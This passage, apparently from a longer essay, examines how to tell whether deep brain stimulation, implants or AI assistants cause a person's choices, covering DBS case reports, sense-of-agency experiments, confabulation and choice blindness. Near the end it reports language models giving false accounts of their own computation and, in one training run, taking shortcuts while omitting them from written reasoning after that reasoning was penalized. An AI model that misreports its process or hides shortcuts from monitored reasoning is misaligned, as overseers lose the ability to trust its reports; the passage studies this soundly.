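The evidence from Mr. B. is also informal. Nobody planned the interruptions or hid them from him, and the case report does not give their number. A clinic could get stronger evidence by tossing a coin each week for eight weeks to decide whether the device is on, and telling neither Mr. B. nor the person who logs his music. Chance alone would produce a perfect match between the log and the device setting once in 2⁸ = 256 such trials. However, Mr. B. would soon know from his compulsions whether the device was on, and it would be hard to justify bringing back a severe illness to study his musical taste.

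### A patient with no good setting

Switching off stimulation can have much worse effects than returning a patient to his old taste in music. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received DBS of the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later he became manic, with chaotic behavior, delusions of grandeur and serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment came back, but his movement symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. The doctors found no setting between these two states.

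The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, mentally well but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors asked him to choose while he was off stimulation, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was legally committed as he wished.

The comparison is good evidence that his mania depended on the stimulator, at least at that time. It cannot establish which of the two states was authentically his, or whether he was to blame for the debts. It also shows why "off" is a poor substitute for "without the device's influence". Switching the stimulator off restored his judgment but also took away his mobility, so either change could explain a difference in what he did next.

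Better programming of the stimulator can sometimes separate mood changes from symptom relief. Pugh and colleagues reason that if the mood changes come from the tissue doctors need to stimulate, mood and symptom relief should rise and fall together as the settings change. If they come from current spreading into neighboring tissue, doctors should be able to change one without the other. Newer electrodes can steer current in a chosen direction, which makes this easier to test.

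### Two episodes in one patient

*Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson’s Disease*, a case report in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, describes Mr. R., a 66-year-old American with Parkinson's disease who had one episode that changed with his stimulator's settings and one that did not. After deep brain stimulation (DBS) of the subthalamic nucleus, he had more energy, and his daughter compared him to a teenage boy. About five months in, he became so agitated on the way to an appointment that he crushed his glasses and cut his face. The clinic moved the stimulation to a higher contact on the left electrode, away from tissue involved in mood. Two days later, he reported that the anger had gone.

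The clinic had also increased the frequency and length of the pulses because his movements had worsened, so he was receiving more electrical energy than before. The location of the stimulation therefore seems to have mattered more than the total amount. His doctors had reduced his Parkinson's medication about two weeks before the outburst. This may have contributed to the outburst, but it does not explain the quick recovery well.

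Seventeen months after the device was first programmed, Mr. R. became irritable and paranoid and had hallucinations. He swung his cane at his daughter while she was driving along a cliff road. This time nobody had recently changed the settings, and he started to improve before anyone adjusted them. A psychiatrist learned that he had lost his job, was suing his employer, argued daily with his wife and had been drinking heavily on the day of the cane incident. The report attributes the episode to these stresses, alcohol and cognitive decline, and concludes that it cannot be directly attributed to DBS.

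That is probably right about the trigger, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the stimulator played no part. Constant stimulation could have left him less able to cope with a quarrel or a drink, and its effect wouldn't show up as a change in the programming record. Switching the device off during the second episode would have tested this more directly, but his doctors had already judged during the first that doing so would severely impair his movement.

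### Mania that outlasted the stimulation

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mosley, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) describes a 64-year-old Australian factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease who did not return to his earlier state when his stimulator was switched off. His depression and anxiety had lifted as soon as stimulation began, and he had become talkative and a little aggressive. He and his wife were pleased with the change and resisted further adjustments because they feared losing it.

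Nine months after surgery, doctors switched on a second contact on the right electrode to treat the patient's remaining symptoms on his left side. Within about a week of his discharge he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back for an adjustment, and police later stopped him for dangerous driving. He believed his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers, and he threatened to kill his wife.

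When doctors turned the device off, his movement symptoms returned at once, but the mania continued. He spent six weeks in a psychiatric ward, where he took lithium and an antipsychotic, but he never accepted that he had been ill. After his discharge, doctors gradually restored the stimulation to its earlier level, and his good mood came back without the mania. Since he was still taking lithium, it isn't clear whether the earlier setting was safe for him or the lithium was protecting him.

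The mania began soon after the new contact, which supports the claim that it would not have started without the stimulation. The following six weeks refute a separate claim, that it would stop if the stimulation stopped. An on/off comparison tests only whether a state *still* depends on the device. If a patient stays the same when the device is switched off, the device may have started the state anyway, perhaps by changing circuits that did not change back.

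### Other causes and the on/off test

The following table lists the main alternatives to a direct effect of stimulation. A factor that is still present when the device is off cannot by itself explain why a change disappears.

| Possible cause | Does it stop when the device is off? | Consequence for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in medication | No, if the dose stays the same | A reversal counts against it |
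| Damage from inserting the electrodes | No | A reversal counts against it |
| Progress of the disease | No | A reversal counts against it, if the disease is slow |
| Therapy given alongside DBS | No | A reversal counts against it as the whole explanation |
| Relief from the illness | Usually | A reversal cannot separate it from a direct effect |
| The patient's expectations | Yes, if the patient knows the device is off | Only a blinded comparison helps |
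| Lasting brain changes from earlier stimulation | No | The comparison may wrongly clear the device |

Damage from the operation may itself change a patient's mood. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* cites a study by Burdick and colleagues in which patients were angrier one to three months after DBS for Parkinson's disease. Their anger scores did not change when the device was off, and were higher in patients whose surgeons had made more passes with an electrode. Both findings suggest that the surgery, rather than the current, was responsible. The factory supervisor's case is a reason for some caution, because an effect of the current can persist after the device is switched off.

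Expectations may matter as well, especially in psychiatric patients who have waited years for an effective treatment. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial of DBS for severe depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved with active stimulation and 2 of 14 improved with the device implanted but inactive. Another trial, with 16 patients, did find a difference between active and sham stimulation. These samples are too small to establish how large the placebo effect is.

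### How common the changes are

Case reports can show that something happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, since doctors write up the patients who surprise them. For mania, there are some group figures. Parkinson's News Today's *Mania After DBS Tied to Stimulating Specific Brain Regions, Study Finds* describes a French-led study in which 18 of 111 patients (16%) developed mania after DBS of the subthalamic nucleus. Most did so within a week of starting stimulation, and the others after doctors changed where it was delivered. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, a review of 82 patients' charts, reports elevated mood caused by stimulation in nine (11%), but also that such episodes rarely meet the full diagnostic criteria for mania or its milder form. The timing in the French-led study is consistent with stimulation being the cause, which makes the individual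 cases more convincing.

Changes in personality are harder to count. A review of 82 published reports covering 1,398 patients, also cited in Mr. R.'s case report, found them in fewer than 0.5% of patients. But *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2015) reports that 6 of 27 patients (22%) interviewed a year after surgery said their personality had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers said the same of the patients. The rate among the interviewed patients is more than forty times the review's, probably largely because of who was asked and how, since standard rating scales missed the changes that people described in the interviews.

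This study, part of the ELSA-DBS project, cannot separate the effects of stimulation from those of surgery, altered medication or another year of Parkinson's disease. But it does show that patients and the people close to them often disagree. A patient whose self-awareness is affected may be the last to notice a change, and a spouse may object to new behavior for reasons that have little to do with whether the patient has changed as a person.

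To avoid imposing a definition of personality, De Haan and colleagues asked 18 patients with OCD whether they felt, thought or acted differently after DBS, and whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one felt less herself overall. Some of the thirteen called themselves a different person and others insisted they were the same, but both meant that they could finally act without the compulsions. A yes/no question about personality change, such as the one in the ELSA-DBS interviews, may miss that these patients were describing the same change.

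De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and therapists suggested some who had unusual stories or could tell them well, so the 13 out of 18 is not an estimate for all patients. The interviews are more useful for showing how a change of settings can affect a particular desire. One woman found her greatly increased libido completely alien to her, as if it belonged to someone standing next to her. After a change in the settings, she felt that "now it's me again".

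Mr. B. thought he had become the man he would have been without OCD, partly because he saw his father's habits in himself. His wife was glad about his recovery but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers, didn't notice when people were annoyed with him, and told friends at length about DBS research. The couple cannot settle the disagreement by comparing him with his earlier self, because his illness began when he was 13. Switching off the device would bring back his severe OCD, and neither of them regards him in that state as the healthy Mr. B.

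Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argue that ethicists had turned a few striking cases into an unchallenged story. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles. Pugh and colleagues, citing this review, report that only eight of the first-hand studies (12.5%) gave significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity, agency and related traits, and that none of the eight had a control group. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that many reported changes may come from difficulty adjusting to life after a long illness, or from psychiatric problems that the illness had masked.

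Pugh and colleagues accept that the personality changes are relatively rare and that the field needs better data. But they dispute what those data would settle, because ordinary control groups cannot separate the effects of stimulation from those of symptom relief unless the groups improve equally. They add that a personality change matters to the patient whatever caused it, so the causal question is not the most important one.

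This is reasonable advice for a clinic that has to decide whether to warn or support a patient. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what drove a decision. The stimulator may have removed an obstacle, by relieving Mr. B.'s OCD and freeing him to explore music, or it may have influenced what he liked, by making one kind of sound rewarding. The difference matters for deciding whose agency his record collection expressed, even though it might not matter to his doctors.

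In a later reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen warn that exaggerated claims could frighten people away from a treatment that would help them. They still call unintended changes a critical ethical concern and ask for reliable ways to measure them. The imbalance they complained of persists. In *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) found 77 relevant publications from 2014 to 2024, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, 10 were interview studies and only 2 had quantitative data. Two is very few, even allowing for the fact that they searched for discussions of ethics and so would have missed many purely clinical studies.

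This evidence establishes fairly well that stimulation can cause mania in a minority of Parkinson's patients, but the evidence that it directly changes personality more broadly is much weaker.

### Enabling a state and choosing an act

If a patient enters some state whenever the device is on and leaves it whenever the device is off, over many blinded trials with nothing else changing, then the state depended on the device, given this patient's brain, illness and circumstances. This does not show that the device would produce the same state in someone else. De Haan and colleagues describe Mr. B.'s new taste as exceptional, and their other participants generally kept their interests.

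The stimulation enabled a state in which a country singer's music moved Mr. B., but he chose what to do in that state, for reasons he could explain. His stimulators delivered 185 pulses a second at 5 volts, and nothing in those settings specified that singer. He heard "Ring of Fire" because a radio station happened to play it. He then looked for more of the same, judged the later recordings better, and bought them. His purchases depended on the stimulation, but that does not mean the device chose them. They also depended on the radio station, and nobody would say that the station decided to buy the CDs.

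But the word "enabled" can describe very different effects. Stimulation may lift an anxiety that was keeping someone at home, or produce an urge so strong that the person can hardly consider anything else. An on/off comparison would give the same result for both, so telling them apart requires looking at how the person behaves while the device is on. Mr. B. could do without his records when he had to, whereas the Dutch patient had lost the capacity to judge his own situation, so he ran up his debts with far less deliberation.

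### Adaptive stimulation

Conventional DBS uses fixed settings, so "on" always means the same thing. Adaptive (closed-loop) stimulation lacks this advantage because it adjusts its settings as it runs. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, so the problem now extends beyond research devices.

The brain activity that controls the pulses depends partly on earlier pulses and partly on whatever the patient is doing. Suppose a patient placed reckless bets whenever stimulation was high. The stimulation may have made him reckless, or the excitement of the casino may have changed his brain activity, which led the device to increase the stimulation and, separately, led him to bet. A fixed setting rules out the second explanation because excitement can't change the pulses.

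Switching the device off still tests whether a state depends on having it at all, but it doesn't show what a particular adjustment did at a given moment. "On" is also no longer a single condition, because the stimulation may be quite different on two days when the device is on.

Researchers could get around some of this by recording one day's pattern of pulses and replaying it on another day, regardless of what the brain is doing. If the recklessness followed the replayed pulses, the pulses would be the more likely cause. Alternatively, the device could skip a small share of its adjustments at random, so that the patient's condition didn't determine which ones it skipped. Both methods need many repetitions and an effect that fades quickly, so neither would have helped much with the factory supervisor's six weeks of mania.

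### Withdrawing an AI assistant

An equivalent test for the hospital physician would be to take away her AI assistant and see what changes. Moods and musical tastes last, so doctors can watch them come and go in the same person as a stimulator is switched on and off. But the physician diagnoses a given patient once, and if she does it again without the assistant's list, she will remember the list. The hospital has to compare diagnoses of different patients instead, some made with the assistant and some without.

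Suppose it hides the ranked diagnoses for a random half of 200 similar patients. She is right in 90 of the 100 cases with the list and 84 of the 100 without it, so, ignoring sampling error, the list raises her accuracy by 6 percentage points. For each hundred patients, the list may have corrected 6 diagnoses and caused no new errors. Or it may have corrected all 16 that she would have got wrong alone and caused 10 new errors, for the same net gain. So the list changed whether she was right in anywhere from 6 to 26 cases out of a hundred, and we can't tell from these figures which cases they were.

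The software is easier to investigate than a brain in one respect. If the hospital has kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, an engineer can rerun it on the same record with one entry removed and see whether the ranking changes. This test can show what led to the software's suggestion in a particular case, but not how the physician would have responded to a different one.

The hospital also has to decide which parts of the assistant to withdraw. If it removes the whole assistant, she loses the filter and has to go through several hundred entries while a patient waits. If she then makes more mistakes, lack of time might be the cause, just as the Dutch patient's life changed off stimulation because he could not get out of bed. Hiding the ranking but keeping the filter would isolate the ranking's influence, much as Mr. R.'s clinic changed one contact without shutting down the device.

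An unchanged result would not rule out the software's influence either, because the physician may by now think of heart failure first out of habit, even when the screen is blank. Such a habit would persist without the software, at least for a while. Comparing her with physicians who never used the assistant would help to detect it, although they may differ from her in other ways. Waiting some months before testing might also help, but she could be relearning old skills during that time.

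An assistant that is always running also gives its user few chances to notice its effects. Pugh and colleagues point out that most drugs wear off between doses, so patients regularly find out what they are like with less of the drug, whereas DBS usually continues until someone decides to reduce or stop it. Software built into the patient record is more like DBS in this respect. Scheduled days without it would let the physician notice the difference, though her patients would probably get somewhat worse care on those days if the software is good.

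Even a perfect withdrawal test would show only that her diagnosis depends on the list, which can be true whether she weighs the ranking or copies the top line. She would also make more mistakes without a blood test for clots, but nobody thinks the blood test makes her diagnoses.

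## Feeling in control and explaining one's own decisions

The obvious way to find out whether the physician weighed the ranking or copied the top line is to ask her whether she felt in control and what her reasons were. Psychologists have tested how accurately people answer both questions, mostly with simple movements and choices where the researchers already knew the true answer.

### Measuring the sense of agency

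The simplest measure of feeling in control is a rating. A researcher asks "Did you make that happen?" and the participant answers yes or no, or picks a number on a scale. Ratings are easy to collect, but people can arrive at them by reasoning. Someone who knows that pressing a button plays a tone will say they caused the tone, whether or not they felt that they did.

Many psychologists therefore also use intentional binding, the felt shortening of the time between a voluntary act and its effect. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original experiment, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. They press a key when they like, a tone follows, and they report where the hand stood when they pressed or when they heard the tone. In other blocks they only press the key or only hear the tone, which gives a baseline for each judgment. Suppose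 the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press. If a participant judges the press 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the felt interval has shrunk to 190 milliseconds.

The method is attractive because participants usually don't know what they are revealing. There is also some evidence that binding varies with the feeling of control. *The Power of Suggestion* reports weaker binding when a posthypnotic suggestion made people experience their deliberate acts as involuntary.

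But psychologists disagree about what binding measures. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (Buehner, 2012) found that mechanical causes also produce binding, which suggests that it reflects a belief that one event caused another. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion. It used virtual reality to match what participants saw and felt, and found that binding was equally strong whether they pressed a button themselves or watched a virtual hand press it.

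Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, pointed out that the usual baseline removes the person's movement along with their agency. In both conditions of their second experiment, participants pressed a key and saw a symbol change color. In one condition, the symbol had been changing color all along, so it seemed that it would have changed anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only when the symbol had not already been changing, but binding did not differ between the conditions.

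Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defend the original interpretation. They repeated the virtual-hand experiment and could not reproduce its result. In their first version, 26 people estimated the interval at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button and 335 when a virtual hand did. However, participants moved only when they pressed the button themselves, so the difference could still arise because movement itself alters the perception of time, as Gutzeit and colleagues suspect.

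Even if Wiesing and Zimmermann are right about groups, binding is a poor guide to any one person. A conference abstract that shares their title, *Intentional binding*, reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study and 11 of 20 in a public dataset had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the act or its effect. Binding also agrees only loosely with ratings. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found a correlation between the two only for active movements at the shortest of three delays. So nobody could tell from the physician's sense of time whether she had decided for herself. Ratings are flawed too, but people giving them are at least asked directly about their feeling of control.

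### Reversing the output of an implant

Ratings are more informative when the experimenter controls whether a machine does what its user intended. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, did this with a man with a spinal cord injury who had used an implanted BCI for two years. An array of 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex picked up his attempts to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. Software identified which movement he was attempting, and a stimulator on his forearm made the muscles contract.

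On each trial, a cue told him which movement to make. Once the software recognized his attempt, the system produced either that movement or its opposite. In the first experiment, he saw the result on a virtual arm displayed over his own hidden arm, while the stimulator gave him a sensation but no movement. In the second, he felt his real hand move while the virtual hand stayed still. The third gave him both kinds of feedback, which sometimes conflicted. After each of more than 800 trials, he was asked to answer yes or no to "Was it you who generated the movement?" and rate his confidence from 0 to 100.

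| Movement he saw | Movement he felt | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | None | 93.8% |
| Opposite | None | 5.2% |
| None | Intended | 97.5% |
| None | Opposite | 8.8% |
| Intended | Intended | 100% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |
| Opposite | Intended | 68.9% |
| Intended | Opposite | 52.2% |

When his hand closed after he had tried to open it, he nearly always denied having generated the movement. He was wrong about the cause, since the hand would not have moved if he hadn't tried to open it, but right in the sense that the movement did not serve his goal. His sense of agency was therefore a fairly good guide to whether the device had carried out his intention, but a poor guide to whether he had helped cause the movement.

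The last row of the table is less reassuring. When his real hand did the opposite of what he intended but the virtual hand did what he intended, he claimed the movement as his own about half the time. Perhaps he was sometimes answering about the virtual hand. His confidence was at least lower, averaging 55, compared with 84 when everything matched.

In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the recordings to find what influenced his answers when sight and touch disagreed. Whether sight or touch matched his intention explained very little. But a rhythm of about 8 cycles per second in his motor cortex tended to be at a different point in its cycle before movements he later said were his than before those he said were not. The difference was greatest about a quarter of a second before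 the hand moved. So when sight and touch conflicted, his answer depended partly on the state of his brain before the movement began.

Serino and colleagues found that recordings from the implant, like his testimony, can be an unreliable guide to what he intended. After the stimulator moved his hand, activity in his motor cortex came to resemble the movement he had felt more than the one he had intended. The software read his intention more accurately when the two matched, but when they conflicted, the recorded signal shifted toward the opposite of the intended movement within about half a second. An engineer who relied on the later part of the recording could therefore misidentify his intention.

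These results come from one very practiced user, who may have learned which sensations went with which movement. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of non-invasive BCIs, found a smaller gap. Participants said yes on 58% to 84% of trials with matching feedback, depending on the delay, and on 20% to 34% of trials with opposing feedback.

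People can also feel in control of a device that is not responding to them. *Mine Works Better* describes experiments in which BCI users felt agency over successes that their brain signals had not produced. In one of them, adding false successes to a robot's genuine ones raised users' average rating from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. But in *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, sham feedback produced enough felt agency to meet the researchers' threshold in a training phase but not in the phase that followed.

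### Living with an implant that gives advice

Trials in these experiments last seconds, whereas *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with people who had lived with a device. They were six of the fifteen Australians who received an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, an algorithm fitted to each patient estimated the risk of a seizure, and a handheld unit displayed the forecast. The patient could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

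The implant could influence decisions only through what patients saw and heard, because it did not stimulate the brain. In this respect it was closer to the physician's assistant than to a deep brain stimulator, but some patients' reactions were extreme. Patient 6 at first found the device alien, then came to regard it as part of herself. "It became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself". Patient 3 had spent years pretending that her epilepsy did not exist. Her unit seemed to be always beeping and red, which made her feel that "I had no control", and she became depressed again.

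The other four patients gave less dramatic accounts. Three said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one mostly ignored it. Gilbert and colleagues warn that interviews like these cannot show whether the patients' accounts are accurate. Patient 6 said she had become better at making good decisions, but she also said she felt she could do anything, so she was overestimating at least some of her abilities.

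Patient 3 had new information about her own brain, yet she felt less in control. Her forecasts may have been too constant to act on, so her case is an imperfect example of someone gaining ability while feeling less ownership. Writing with AI is a clearer example. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) found that people who produced personal messages with a language model did not consider themselves the owners of the text, though they tended not to credit the AI publicly. The more influence participants had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Users of sham BCIs, by contrast, felt they owned results they had not influenced.

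In *Does AI Brain Implant Compromise Agency?*, Miletić and Gilbert (2020) explain how a device could make a person feel more in control while making them less independent of it. The more accurate the device's forecasts are, the less reason a rational user has to act against them. They think this may strengthen self-determination, because the user chooses among better options. Following accurate forecasts would also push the user's Douer-Meyer responsibility score toward zero. Patient 6, for example, could have felt most like herself on the days she followed the device most closely.

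Losing a device can hurt more than one would expect if the user's feeling of having merged with it were simply mistaken. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* follows one participant in a seizure prediction trial over six years. The patient reported a greater capacity to act with the implant and lasting trauma after its removal. Interviews cannot distinguish the loss of part of oneself from the loss of useful warnings, but they make it hard to dismiss the merging as a figure of speech.

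### Agency over forming a decision

Most of this research concerns whether people feel that they made something move or happen. That is of limited use for the physician, who can be quite sure that she signed the note and still wonder where the diagnosis came from. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring the sense of agency at three levels:

- **Decision:** the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, as in "I chose this option".
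- **Action:** the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement.
- **Outcome:** the experience of causing an effect in the world.

A person can have more agency at one level than at another. Someone who decides to keep quiet makes a decision without making a movement. Someone who adopts an AI system's suggestion fully controls the keyboard, and perhaps the result, but the option, the framing and even the justification came from the system. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of agency over the decision but leave measures of agency over the outcome unchanged. In the proposed test, participants would silently commit to one of two options, sometimes after an AI had strongly recommended one, and then rate how far the decision was their own.

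Nobody has yet run this test, and there is little other evidence. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, screened 434 publications on human-computer interaction and found 27 that examined agency in technology meant to support thinking. They found no objective measure in use for such tasks and suggested one based on brain waves. In data from 27 people playing a card game involving risk, activity in two brain-wave bands changed when participants believed an AI was helping them. But believing that help is available could also change how hard someone concentrates, and the recordings alone cannot distinguish this from a change in the sense of agency.

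Kong's distinction is worth adopting, because asking the physician "Did you decide this?" is different from asking "Did you order this?" However, the prediction assumes that people can feel the AI's influence. Kong cites an experiment in which participants reported about as much agency when they believed one of their thoughts had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had. This suggests that people can have a sense of agency over a mental act, and that a belief is enough to produce it. If the physician doesn't notice an AI's suggestion, her rating might not change, so the measure would fail in the cases where a hospital most needs it.

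### A reason from the half that did not see

People's explanations of their decisions can be checked against the facts, so asking for them seems more promising than asking about feelings. The best-known evidence against trusting those explanations comes from split-brain patients. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers joining the two hemispheres of the brain.

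Michael Gazzaniga, who began testing such patients in the 1960s as a graduate student, needed a way to show something to one hemisphere only. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe the solution. The procedure works like this:

1. The patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen.
2. The experimenter flashes a word or picture to the left of that point for about a quarter of a second, so that the patient has no time to look straight at it.
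3. Information from the left half of the visual field goes to the right hemisphere. With the corpus callosum cut, it cannot take its usual route to the left.
4. The patient responds with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mostly controls, by pointing, drawing or picking up an object.
5. The experimenter asks aloud for an explanation. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech, so the answer comes from the side that did not receive the picture.

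In one recorded demonstration, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. Another patient, whose right hemisphere could read, stood up when the words "stand up" appeared on his left. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

That answer is a confabulation, a false explanation given without awareness that it is made up. In the most famous example, which Gazzaniga and LeDoux describe in *The Integrated Mind* (1978), a patient saw a chicken claw on the right side of the screen and a snowy scene on the left, then chose matching pictures from a set in full view. He picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The first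 part of his explanation was probably correct, but the second was false because the shovel went with the snow. He gave both in the same matter-of-fact way.

Gazzaniga called the process behind such answers the "interpreter". In his theory, the left hemisphere continually builds a story that makes sense of what the person does, including acts it did not start. Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, notes that the interpreter depends on inference as well as language. LeDoux and colleagues recount that the researchers drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. On this account, an act the patient did not seem to initiate creates discomfort, and finding a reason relieves it. This may be true, but the demonstrations don't establish it, because a patient who was only trying to answer the experimenter's question would say much the same thing.

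The speaking hemisphere may also have known more than it seemed to. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review whose lead author is not the de Haan who interviewed Mr. B., reports that split-brain patients can indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something appeared anywhere in view. Patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name it. These patients also act as one person in many other respects.

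If so, the man who stood up may have known that something had flashed on the screen, which would make his answer less uninformed than the classic account implies. His answer was still false, because he did not stand up in order to stretch. The more serious limitation is that the famous examples come from very few patients. They show that a person can invent a reason and believe it, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

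### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested people with intact brains in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

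Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% including those they said afterwards they had suspected. For the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons could have applied to either face, but others fitted only the face they had not chosen. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

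The same group repeated the result with matters people might care about more. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and most did not notice when they received the one they had rejected. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people filled in a survey on moral questions, and the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some participants may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it, but that is unlikely to explain their detailed arguments.

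An older experiment is closer to the physician's ranked list. Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

A physician who chose one of several diagnoses partly because it came first might therefore sincerely give a medical reason instead. She could also defend an assessment drafted for her that differed from the one she had in mind before reading it. Her training makes this less likely than with faces or jam, because she can check a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. But because good medical reasons are available, a false explanation is also easier to construct and harder to spot.

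### Remembering whose idea it was

Hospitals usually ask for explanations weeks after the event, when people also make memory errors. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 participants came up with ideas and wrote them out in more detail, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI.

Participants were less accurate in remembering the source of work done with AI than of work done alone. Their memory was worst when either the person or the chatbot had the idea and the other elaborated it. We would expect this if people judge the source of an idea partly by remembering the effort of producing it. Someone who has worked on a chatbot's idea remembers the work and may take it as a sign that the idea was their own.

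Close coupling consists largely of such mixed cases, including many in the notes that the assistant drafts and the physician edits. Smith could easily trace the carrot bouquet because it was so odd and he told people about it. He would find it much harder to trace an ordinary phrase in one of his replies. A month later, people may claim an AI's idea as their own without lying, or mistakenly credit the AI with an idea of theirs.

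### Whether the AI's account is any better

The hospital could also ask the assistant why it ranked heart failure first. A language model can answer fluently, but it generates the answer the same way it generates any other text, and the answer may not describe the computation that produced the ranking.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a simple case of this, in which researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That would be a good explanation of how a person gets 95, and it presumably came from the many such explanations in the training data. Like the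 split-brain patient who made the remark about the chicken shed, the model had no access to the real process and gave a plausible one instead.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence because it can influence the answer, but it is still incomplete. Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. One model's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and another's in about 39%.

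Training can make the omissions worse. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty made the written reasoning a worse guide to the model's behavior, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes there.

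Hospitals could make the same mistake with their staff. If a physician gets into trouble for writing that she followed the software, she and her colleagues will probably stop writing it, even if they rely on the software as much as before.

### How much a report is worth

A "yes, I decided that" is useful evidence to the extent that people say it more often when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two rates measures its strength:

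strength of a "yes" = *P*(yes | the person decided) / *P*(yes | the person did not)

If both possibilities start out equally likely, a ratio of 1 leaves them equally likely, and a ratio of 18 raises the probability of the favored one to about 95%. The experiments give some idea of the range.

| Situation | Ratio | Probability after a "yes", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Implant user sees the intended or the opposite movement | 93.8 / 5.2 ≈ 18 | 95% |
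| Implant user's sight and touch disagree | 68.9 / 52.2 ≈ 1.3 | 57% |
| Choice of faces, if people always accept the face they really chose | 100 / 74 ≈ 1.4 | 57% |

These figures come from very different tasks, and in the first two rows "decided" means only that the person intended the movement he saw or the one his real hand made. The figures can't be applied to a hospital, but they do suggest when to trust a person's report. The implant user's reports were reliable when he had a definite intention and immediate feedback that clearly matched it or didn't. Close coupling often removes those conditions. If the physician had no diagnosis in mind before she read the list, she has nothing to compare it with, and agreeing with it will feel to her like making the decision herself.

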